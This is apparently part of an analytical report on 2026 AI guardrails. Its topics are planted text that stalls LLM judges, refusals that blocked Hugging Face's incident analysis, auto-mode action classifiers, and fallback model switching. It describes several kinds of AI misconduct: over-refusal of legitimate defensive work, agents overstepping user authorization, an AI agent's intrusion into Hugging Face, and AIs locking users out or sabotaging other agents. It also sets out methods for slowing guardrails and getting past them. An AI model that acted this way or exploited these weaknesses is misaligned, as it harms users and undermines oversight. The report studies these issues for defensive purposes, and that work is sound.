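In the supervised layout, a supervisor gave tasks to four workers that shared one guardrail, which handled one check at a time. When one worker's material stalled the guardrail, the others had to queue for 113 to 146 seconds. The affected worker used more than 12 minutes of guardrail time, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%.

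These waits are much shorter than 12 minutes. The affected worker probably used its guardrail time in several checks, and the other workers' checks ran in between. Zhou and colleagues describe the attack as "paralyzing the entire system", but the system still did about three quarters of its normal work, so "slowing" would be more accurate. If more than four workers shared one guardrail, more of them would have to wait, but the experiment didn't test this.

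The shared queue also makes the cause of the delay harder to find. The other three workers never read the planted document, so checking their inputs would reveal nothing unusual. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that connecting agents can create failures that none of them would have alone. The wait for a shared guardrail is a simple example. A separate queue for each worker would confine the delay to the one that read the document.

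### A coding agent that rates its own actions

Zhou and colleagues also tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with no separate judge. The model that proposes an action must also label it as low, medium or high risk. The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, which took about 9.2 seconds to rate an action when there was no planted text.

The researchers planted text in a project's files and had the agent fix real software bugs. The model's reasoning grew to between 5.5 and 25.9 times its usual length on average, depending on the type of file. The average was highest for the README, the file that introduces a project. The agent reads it early, and the text then stays in the history for every later rating.

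According to Zhou and colleagues, this raised the guardrail time for one task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. These figures appear to be calculated, not timed. A typical task has 15 to 30 actions, and 15 actions at 9.2 seconds each take 138 seconds. Multiplying that by 25.9 gives 59.6 minutes, which assumes that the time grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The true time may be shorter, because part of the 9.2 seconds presumably goes to work that doesn't grow, such as processing the history. But a task with 30 actions would take twice as long.

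The sample is also unclear. The researchers describe 20 bug-fixing tasks, but their summary of results includes only three for each type of file. The reasoning more than tripled on all three tasks for the README, but on only one for comments in the code.

The planted text also made the ratings less accurate. The model never rated an action as high risk without the text, but it gave legitimate actions medium and high risk ratings when the text was in the README or a configuration file. If the developer has set the agent to block risky actions or ask for approval, these false positives would interrupt ordinary work, on top of the delay. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many actions the model misrated.

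Clearing the conversation history can end a persistent refusal, but here it helps only until the agent opens the file again. The text remains in the project and can slow down every later session, including other developers' sessions. Someone has to find and delete it, but a developer whose agent is merely slow may not think to look.

### What a time limit can and can't do

An obvious remedy is to stop the check after a fixed time. Zhou and colleagues tried this with an agent that shopped on a website they had built. GPT-4o-mini ran the agent, and a guardrail called WebGuard rated the risk of each action. The agent attempted ten tasks, such as searching for a product or checking out, under four conditions:

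| Condition | Tasks completed | Average guardrail time per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds | 0 |
| Planted text, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds | 5 |
| Planted text, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds | 17 |
| Planted text, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds | 34 |

Without a limit, the slowest checkout needed almost 22 minutes of guardrail time over 15 steps, compared with about 10 seconds on the clean site.

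When the system failed open, the agent completed a checkout in 11 steps, and the guardrail timed out on 10 of them. The agent entered the payment details and submitted the order without a completed safety review. The purchase was part of the assigned task, so it caused no harm. But the guardrail would also have failed to check these steps if a planted instruction had changed the delivery address.

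When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. This protected the customer from unreviewed purchases, but in most cases the customer couldn't complete the shopping.

The differences in completed tasks are too small to mean much. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent completed more tasks when the guardrail failed open than on the clean site because timeouts let it skip false positives, but the gap is one task in ten. The timings are also odd. Five checks timed out in the condition without a time limit, and steps in the last condition averaged longer than the 30-second limit. The software may have had another limit, or the agent may have retried blocked actions. The number of blocked actions is firmer evidence than the timings or completion rates.

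The limit saved a lot of computing by cutting the guardrail's average output from 31,203 tokens per task to 2,409 when the system failed open and 5,644 when it failed closed. A time limit would also keep one worker from occupying a shared guardrail for 12 minutes, but the system would still lack the missing verdict.

The researchers applied the same rule to every action. After a timeout, a shop could instead let product searches proceed but block payments. An attacker could still prevent purchases, but couldn't get an unreviewed one through. The shop could also ask a person to decide. In the experiment, that would have meant 34 requests over ten tasks. OWASP lists overwhelming human reviewers as a threat, because people who have to approve too many actions may stop examining them carefully.

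It is less certain that the delay let anything harmful through in the multi-agent experiment. Zhou and colleagues first call a safety bypass a "plausible consequence" of failing open, but later write that the judge used up its token allowance and passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. They don't say how often this happened or what the content was. Without those details, the bypass is better treated as an inference than as a measured result.

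### Filters, stronger judges and shorter answers

A trained classifier that screened text for injected instructions before it reached the judge missed the planted texts. It gave them less than a 0.1% probability of being an attack, but gave familiar kinds of injection close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also expect perplexity filters to fail, because the planted texts are fluent English, unlike the gibberish that such a filter caught in the 2024 jamming study. They report no measurements for this.

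They also argue that a more capable judge makes the problem worse because it follows the planted text more faithfully. Their results are mixed. In a comparison on the shopping site, planted text multiplied the time per check by 27.6 with GPT-4o-mini, but only by 6.9 with DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason at length. This may be partly because a model that normally writes a long analysis has less room to multiply it. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, produced the longest analysis in any of the tests, at more than 520,000 characters, but this was only 26 times its usual length. For an agent waiting on the check, the delay in seconds matters more than the multiple.

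ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer, was trained to answer briefly and held up better. It checks each action three times and normally writes about 170 tokens per check. Planted text alone did little to lengthen its answers. The researchers raised the time per action from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds only by also forcing the model to continue after it would have stopped. They assume an attacker can't change how the guardrail runs, so the longer time doesn't show what a planted document could do.

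Short answers therefore look like the most promising defense in the paper, although Zhou and colleagues present the ShieldAgent result as another successful attack. But a shorter analysis may cover less of the task, and the experiments didn't measure how many dangerous actions a judge that gives short answers would miss.

Several of the models in these tests, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were already old by June 2026. Zhou and colleagues chose OpenHands because they couldn't see the output of the guardrails in commercial coding agents, so it is unknown whether the same texts would stall the judges in Codex or Claude Code. They report no case of anyone using the method outside their own tests.

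## Incident responders blocked by hosted models, July to August 2026

Guardrails can stop an investigation even when nobody has planted anything to trigger them. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to use hosted models, which run on their providers' computers, to investigate a break-in. Guardrails blocked the work because the evidence contained many real attack commands. The team finished the analysis on its own machines with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

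Over several days that month, an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems and gained access to a few datasets and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later announced that its models had done this during an internal test of their hacking skills, with their usual cyber restrictions reduced.

### The blocked analysis

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team wanted AI agents to analyze all of them, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which had to include large amounts of the attacker's commands and code.

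Hugging Face didn't name the models until July 27, in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they were Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and their guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. The team couldn't simply remove the text that triggered the guardrails, because it was the evidence.

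The team switched to GLM-5.2, which China's Z.ai had released a month earlier. The team used a compressed version of the model to decode the attacker's scrambled data and build an interface for examining the log. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's systems.

Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. It reports that AI did in hours what would usually take days, but that describes the whole analysis. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, later wrote that the switch delayed the response, but didn't say by how long. Hugging Face also doesn't specify whether the guardrails blocked its requests before or after it had shut the attacker out. If the attacker was already gone, the refusals took up some staff time, but otherwise they could have given the attacker longer to work.

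### How often models refuse defenders

In March, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) had measured how often models refuse this kind of work. The study tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%.

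The rates varied widely by task:

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

The log analysis prompts in the last row had little wording in common with attacks, whereas Hugging Face was submitting the attack commands themselves. This may explain why the row seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience. The researchers' program put each prompt in the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last on the list, so a question about malware in a log would count as malware analysis.

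The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when students mentioned that they were authorized or on the defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they did not). Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them falsely.

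The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization, but the published rates imply there were only about ten such prompts. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers rewrote refused prompts to remove the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second try without any changes, and the researchers don't report testing that. The study is good evidence that claiming authorization doesn't reduce refusals, but weaker evidence that it increases them.

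The researchers' program found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". It flagged 50% of a sample of 200 responses, but three of the researchers checked the sample and judged 35% to be refusals. The researchers conclude that their reported rates are upper bounds. However, the program also missed some refusals. The figures imply that 35 of the 100 responses it flagged weren't refusals and that 5 of the 100 it didn't flag were. Unflagged responses were far more common in the full set, so the two kinds of error could roughly cancel out.

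The study covers single questions and model refusals, not hard stops. Campbell and colleagues didn't test any agents, but they expect agents to fare worse than people, because an agent might leave a system exposed and report the job complete. An agent's standing instructions often state that it has permission to analyze threats, so it would be useful to know whether such statements make current models more likely to refuse.

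### Who should decide what a model may do

One of the students' prompts asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A defender could use such a program to find weak accounts, but an attacker could use it to break into them, which is the main reason providers restrict cyber work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. OpenAI therefore gives verified defenders more freedom than the public.

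*The safety penalty*, by Cisco Talos, argues that security teams should have the final say over what their AI may do. The penalty is the time defenders lose when a model refuses a request. Attackers avoid it by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. In a later newsletter, Cisco Talos proposes that teams build guardrails into their own software, so that they could temporarily lift individual restrictions with proper authorization. It also warns that an adversary could deliberately derail an investigation, as the June malware's developers apparently tried to do.

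Talos is right that a provider's guardrail has little information about who is asking. But its claim that attackers face no penalty is true only if the unrestricted models are as good as the restricted ones. In June, CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. That gap of about four months is short, but it still delays attackers' access to the strongest tools. The break-in at Hugging Face also supports the providers' caution, since OpenAI was running its models without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

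*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a broader conclusion from David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's permissive safeguards also allow it to help agents develop exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai itself held back the weights of the next version for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

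Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. It wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face benefits from this advice because its business depends on open models, but the advice fits what happened. One blocked investigation is a good reason to have a backup model, but it doesn't show that the public should have unrestricted access to the strongest models.

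### What a model of one's own costs

Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to switch models at short notice. Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) explains how other companies can set up an open model in advance. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. The four-bit version Hugging Face used needs roughly 380 gigabytes, which is still far more than an ordinary computer has.

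Talos warns that buying the processors can take months and that most security teams lack the specialists to run them. A company can instead rent machines to run its chosen model, but capacity without the provider's own filters is often scarce, and shared machines may have the same guardrails. Talos also suggests that companies in one industry could pay for a shared model, though they would all need it at once if the whole industry were attacked.

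A model that answers every question may still give poor answers. Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found no clear winner. Higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. Talos recommends that teams test models several times on their own cases, with the prompts and tools their analysts use.

The team also takes over responsibility for safety. An attacker's log could contain an indirect prompt injection. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to such hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it tested, but the comparison is limited. A company can reduce the danger by giving the agent read access to a copy of the log and no tools that change anything else.

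Companies also cannot count on a steady supply of better open models, as Z.ai's delay shows. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A copy that a company has already downloaded will keep working but gradually fall behind the attackers' tools.

### What verification can establish

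OpenAI started its verified program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it added more levels of access and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. By August its Daybreak security project had separate Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and at first limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

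Anthropic's program had one level of access until October, when the company introduced three. The lowest, Defense Access, covers the work Hugging Face needed, including incident response and malware analysis. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals must show a government ID, and organizations must also provide registration details and describe their security work. The two higher levels are only for organizations and cover authorized attacks that test a system's defenses.

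These checks can establish who an applicant is and whether its business involves security, but not the purpose of a particular request. A classifier can't distinguish an honest employee from a dishonest one, or from a thief with a stolen API key, the password a program uses to reach the model. Anthropic therefore requires organizations to replace keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will no longer accept API keys for Defense Access.

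Both providers also want to be able to check for misuse afterward. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and OpenAI may limit access for customers who don't want their data stored. An approved team may therefore have to give the provider an attacker's files and any stolen passwords in them, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid.

Anthropic warns that even approved users may run into refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. Its program covers Claude Opus, Sonnet and Mythos but not Claude Fable, one of the models that refused Hugging Face. The program relaxes only the safeguards for cyber work, so malware with a planted passage about biological weapons could still cause an approved analyst's request to be blocked.

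### A stop in the middle of an investigation

It is usually too late to apply for access once an attack has started. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. By December it had cut the target for Defense Access to two days, but Hugging Face's analysis took hours. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program after the break-in. That may help next time, but OpenAI's approval does not affect Claude's guardrails.

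Even a company with approval can lose time. On many plans, an administrator must first assign the access to particular users or workspaces. The company's approval also doesn't cover outside investigators it hires. They need their own approval, plus a separate one to work on behalf of clients. Anthropic aims to decide on the client-work approval in about a week.

If a guardrail still stops an approved user's agent, the program has no quick remedy. Anthropic (2026) told one approved applicant by email to report suspected false positives through a form so that its staff could review the block. These reports may improve the classifier later, but they won't restart the stopped agent.

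A self-hosted model can take over within minutes if it is already running and the program around the agent detects the refusal. Talos describes a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a model the team controls. Talos notes that the two models may interpret the same prompt differently, so the team should test the handover as well as each model.

The handover was relatively simple for Hugging Face because reading a log changes nothing, so the team could restart the analysis. It would be harder if an agent were halfway through replacing stolen passwords. The second model would need a reliable record of which passwords the first had replaced, or it might skip some or lock employees out by replacing others twice.

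## Blocking one action or switching models instead of ending the task, March to November 2026

A guardrail can fire without ending the task. In March 2026 Anthropic added an "auto mode" to its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a guardrail blocks a single risky action, gives the agent a reason and lets it try something else. Anthropic also built a way for a fallback model, usually a less capable one, to answer requests that its classifiers refuse outright. Both designs keep more tasks running, but a task can finish with a step missing or on a weaker model than the user chose.

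### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Some turned the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode as a safer choice for long tasks than having no checks.

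According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. If no rule covers the action, Claude Code approves it if it only reads data, and also approves most edits to files in the project folder. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason, usually just the name of the rule that applied, and continues the task.

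This classifier is a language model acting as a judge. By default it blocks the agent from deploying to production, mass-deleting data in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside services, among many other actions. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block that command, and the agent could then delete the local copies or ask what the user meant.

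When Claude Code sends an action to a classifier for review, it includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out most of what the agent has read and everything it has written to justify its actions. A passage on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

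A separate check scans tool results for hidden instructions. It only adds a warning to the text before the agent reads it, and doesn't stop anything.

### Error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter returns a one-word verdict and leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons through the same material at length and decides again. Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

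| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate comes from only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

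If 200 of an agent's actions reach the classifier and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 55%. In auto mode, a wrong block usually leads to one retry instead of ending the whole session.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

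Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. In 110 of the 1,053 sessions, neither the tester nor the classifier would have stopped the command. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the kind of work they were doing.

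*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, one team found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false positives.

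None of these studies measured how often Claude finishes the task after a block. Anthropic says Claude usually finds another way, but gives no number.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review, for Codex in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where most actions need no approval, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that within OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials.

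In an illustration with 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent continued in a safer way after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. The figures don't show whether the seven denials were correct, or whether the four safer alternatives did everything the user wanted.

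Auto-review also misses some dangerous actions. It denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's results, because each company wrote its own test cases.

Blocking one action at a time helps much less when the guardrail wrongly blocks something that nearly every task requires. Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, reports that in July a faulty update made the reviewer treat ordinary git pushes as data theft. A git push uploads finished code to a shared repository, so it is often the last step of a programming job. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

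### When the blocks continue

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. Users can't change either limit.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would be wrongly blocked 20 times in about 5,000 reviewed actions, on average. A legitimate session that reaches a limit has therefore probably triggered the same classifier error several times. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, which an administrator can supply by listing the trusted ones.

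Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to end an unattended run once it reached a limit. In the version documented in November, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

Suppose an overnight job includes copying its results to a company server that isn't listed as trusted. The classifier blocks every attempt, and the agent continues with the rest of the job. By morning the run has ended normally, but the results aren't on the server. Under the old rule, the job would have lost any work after the blocked copy, but the failure would have been easier to notice. Under the new rule, the program that started the job has to check for blocked actions as well as for a final answer.

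Codex still interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

The two products also treat a review that returns no usable verdict differently from an ordinary block. In auto mode, Claude Code blocks the action if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request or if the verdict is unreadable. Anthropic doesn't count the refusals toward the limits. When Anthropic's servers run the review, Claude Code can end the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, so a broken guardrail can still cause a hard stop. In Codex, the agent is told that the review timed out and that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

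Anthropic is more lenient with finished work. The classifier examines a subagent's task before the subagent starts, reviews its actions while it runs, and checks its work at the end. If the last check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report to the main agent, with a warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report comes with a note to verify it. The main agent therefore doesn't lose all of the subagent's work because of one suspicious step, though it has to take the warning into account.

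### Sending a refused request to another model

Blocking an action doesn't help when a classifier cuts off the response itself, because the model that would choose another action has stopped. Anthropic instead lets a different model respond. It sets safeguards for each model according to what that model can do, so a request that is too risky for the strongest model may be acceptable for a weaker one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company chose this design to keep supporting everyday work while limiting misuse.

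The outcome depends on the category that the classifier reports. For Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's own apps, the rules are:

| Category | What it covers | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Help with malware or exploits | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar help | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Help with building competing models | Opus 5 |
| Reasoning extraction | Attempts to copy the model's private reasoning | None |
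| General harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Not specified |

In the apps, switching is on by default. Developers who use the API have to request it. They can then let Anthropic pick a model according to the category, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. A company might name the models itself so that refused requests go only to a model it has tested. But Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only two permitted fallback models for Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and only one for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

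Only a classifier's hard stop causes a switch to another model. If the model itself declines in ordinary text, the program receives that text as the answer. If the first model is overloaded or the server fails, the program gets the error. If every model on the list declines, the program gets the last refusal.

### The handoff and the history

The accounts agent described earlier stopped at invoice 23 when a classifier cut off an email to a firm of security testers. With a fallback model, the run might have continued.

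If the classifier had fired before the model wrote its first word, the API would have sent the same request to the fallback model and returned its answer, with a marker at the start naming both models. The program would have waited a little longer than usual.

In the example, the classifier fired partway through the response, after the model had written that it had paid invoice 23 and would notify the supplier. If the program streams answers, the fallback model gets that sentence and continues from there, but it doesn't get the half-written email. If the program waits for complete answers, the API leaves out everything the first model produced in that response, and the fallback model starts the response again. Either way, the record of the payment is kept, because it is in an earlier part of the history.

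On the next call, the program has to send the conversation back, as always, but it can't return every part of an interrupted response:

| Part of the response | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| The marker that shows where the models changed | Keep it in the same place |
| Text from before the marker | Keep it |
| The first model's private reasoning | Drop it |
| A call to one of the developer's own tools, from before the marker | Drop it |
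| A call to a tool that Anthropic runs, such as web search | Keep it if it has a result; otherwise drop it |
| Anything after the last marker | Keep it |

The email is an unfinished call to one of the developer's own tools. Its text breaks off and it has no result, so the API would reject a history that contained it. The fallback model also continued without the call in its context and will probably write its own email. If the program ran both calls, the supplier could get two emails, or two payments if the classifier had fired during a payment.

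A completed web search is different because its result is already in the response. When the fallback model continues a partial response, Anthropic doesn't run completed searches again. A developer who writes their own retry code and starts the response over may have to pay for those searches twice.

The rule about dropped calls is riskier for a program that runs each tool call as soon as the call is complete. The program could make a payment, then receive the marker and have to drop the payment call from the history. The fallback model would have no record of the payment and might make it again. The program therefore needs its own record of what it has done, such as a checkpoint.

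### An hour on the fallback model

For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, if those requests allow a fallback. This avoids paying for another attempt that the classifier would predictably refuse.

Switching models also prevents many of the repeated refusals that could have left the accounts agent stuck. The testers' line items are still in the history at invoice 24, but the model whose classifier flagged them no longer receives the request. However, the weaker model handles all the remaining invoices, even though 17 are ordinary bills that contain nothing about network attacks. Anthropic also warns that requests may return to the first model at any time, so a program has to be ready for another refusal. The agent could change models more than once during a job of several hours.

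In the apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. The text that caused the first switch may then cause another if it is still in the conversation.

Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the work gets. It says that most requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 don't trigger these measures, but gives no rate. It also hasn't reported how often the fallback model refuses too, or how many agent tasks succeed after a switch.

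People who test models have faced the same uncertainty. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute's testing software, Inspect, handles Claude's refusals. If no one has planned for a refusal, the test usually scores zero, which looks the same as failing the task. A fallback model lets the test continue, but the score then partly reflects a different model, so Inspect records every switch and counts the switches in each test. A company could keep a similar count for its agents and compare finished tasks that switched models with those that didn't. The comparison would answer a question that Anthropic has left open, though only for the company's own work.

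### Requests that the fallback doesn't cover

Subagents need their own fallback settings because the main agent's setting doesn't apply to model calls made by a subagent it starts through a tool. A developer might test the main agent, find that refusals no longer stop it, and then lose a subagent's work to a refusal. Anthropic warns of a similar gap in code that retries failed requests. If that code leaves out the fallback setting, the requests most likely to need a fallback won't have one.

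Anthropic's servers don't support automatic fallback for batches. If the company extracts data from its 40 invoices in one batch and includes the fallback setting, every request returns an error. The program has to run the batch without the setting, collect the refused items and send them to another model separately. Resending them is safe because reading an invoice twice changes nothing.

If the fallback model is overloaded, or the company has used up its allowance for that model, the API doesn't try it and returns the original refusal, which then names a model that the program can contact directly. Anthropic advises companies to reserve enough capacity for the number of refusals they expect. A company that planned for one switch a day could run short of capacity when many of its agents read the same flagged document.

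The automatic version works only through Anthropic's API and one of Google Cloud's two Claude offerings. Customers of other cloud services can use code from Anthropic's programming toolkit to send the second request from their own systems.

Switching can also be expensive, because the fallback model can't reuse the processed copy of a long conversation that the provider stored for the first model, and has to build a new one. Anthropic refunds the extra cost in most cases. Developers who write the retry themselves can claim the refund only within five minutes of the refusal, so a program that waits for a person to approve the switch may lose it.

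### How OpenAI handles flagged requests

OpenAI has used a similar design in Codex, although descriptions of it have changed several times. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that Codex sent requests flagged for suspicious cyber activity to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, and notified the user. After repeated flags, Codex could reroute all of an account's requests.

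In June OpenAI wrote that while an extra safety check ran on a GPT-5.6 request, the user could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. It also wrote that it wouldn't use this control to switch models silently. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned the retry. The response either continued after the check or didn't appear. However, Vaughan was still describing automatic rerouting to GPT-5.2 that month, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI had stopped the rerouting.

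OpenAI's API offers developers less, as *Cybersecurity checks* describes no fallback model. A flagged request to one of OpenAI's strongest cyber models can return an error, sometimes in the middle of a stream. If suspicious traffic passes a certain level, OpenAI may also temporarily cut off access for the whole organization, unless the organization labels its requests with a separate identifier for each user. An agent reading a log full of attack commands could therefore stop a company's other agents.

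### The case against switching models

On November 26, hadad, a user of the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong, argued that simply stopping an agent is better than switching it to another model. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) calls a refusal "destructive" when it harms the user instead of just declining. Its examples include an agent that locks someone out of their own system, one that leaves notes to keep other agents from completing a task, and a guardrail that moves an agent to a weaker model.

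The argument against switching models is that an outsider can trigger the switch. If text about cyberattacks triggers it, an attacker can plant such text where an agent will read it, and a less capable model will then handle the rest of the attacker's material. The guardrail would make the agent easier to manipulate. According to hadad, the AI should stop, tell the user that a safeguard flagged the request, and leave any further action to the provider.

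Anthropic's description of its classifiers supports the first half of this argument. Anthropic tells users that they check files, search results and other material the model reads, so content the user didn't type can trigger a switch.

There is less evidence for the second half. The post doesn't document an attack that succeeded because of a switch, and no tests of such an attack appear to have been published. In the evaluation Anthropic released in August, an outside company made 720 attempts to manipulate each model through planted instructions, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give a result for Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Opus 5 or 5.5 triggers a cyber classifier. Testing that model on the same scenarios would show whether a switch makes an agent easier to manipulate.

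Grouping model switches with lockouts also makes switches sound worse than they usually are. In one case from the post, an AI locked a person out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. In a hypothetical one, a false positive during routine maintenance leads an AI to lock a hospital's medical records while doctors need them. In both cases the AI's action harms people, and hadad is right that an attacker who can make an innocent user look dangerous could exploit such behavior. The post adds that training a model to sabotage users it disapproves of may teach it to do so in other situations. Switching to a weaker model locks nobody out, and the guardrail makes the switch without the model deciding anything.

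Simply stopping can also do damage, as it did when it left the accounts agent with 17 suppliers unpaid and a half-written email. The notice hadad recommends would help if a person were watching, but nobody is there to read it when an agent runs overnight. Anthropic's notice of a model switch has the same problem, and an unattended program can detect the switch only by checking which model answered.

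Users who agree with hadad can turn automatic switching off in Anthropic's apps. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose a weaker model. The API returns a plain refusal by default, but developers can choose something else for each request. For an agent that only summarizes documents, a weaker model is probably better than no summary. For one that reads strangers' emails and can send money, it seems safer to stop and ask a person, as long as the program has saved enough to continue from the same point.

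## Saving, undoing and resuming a stopped task

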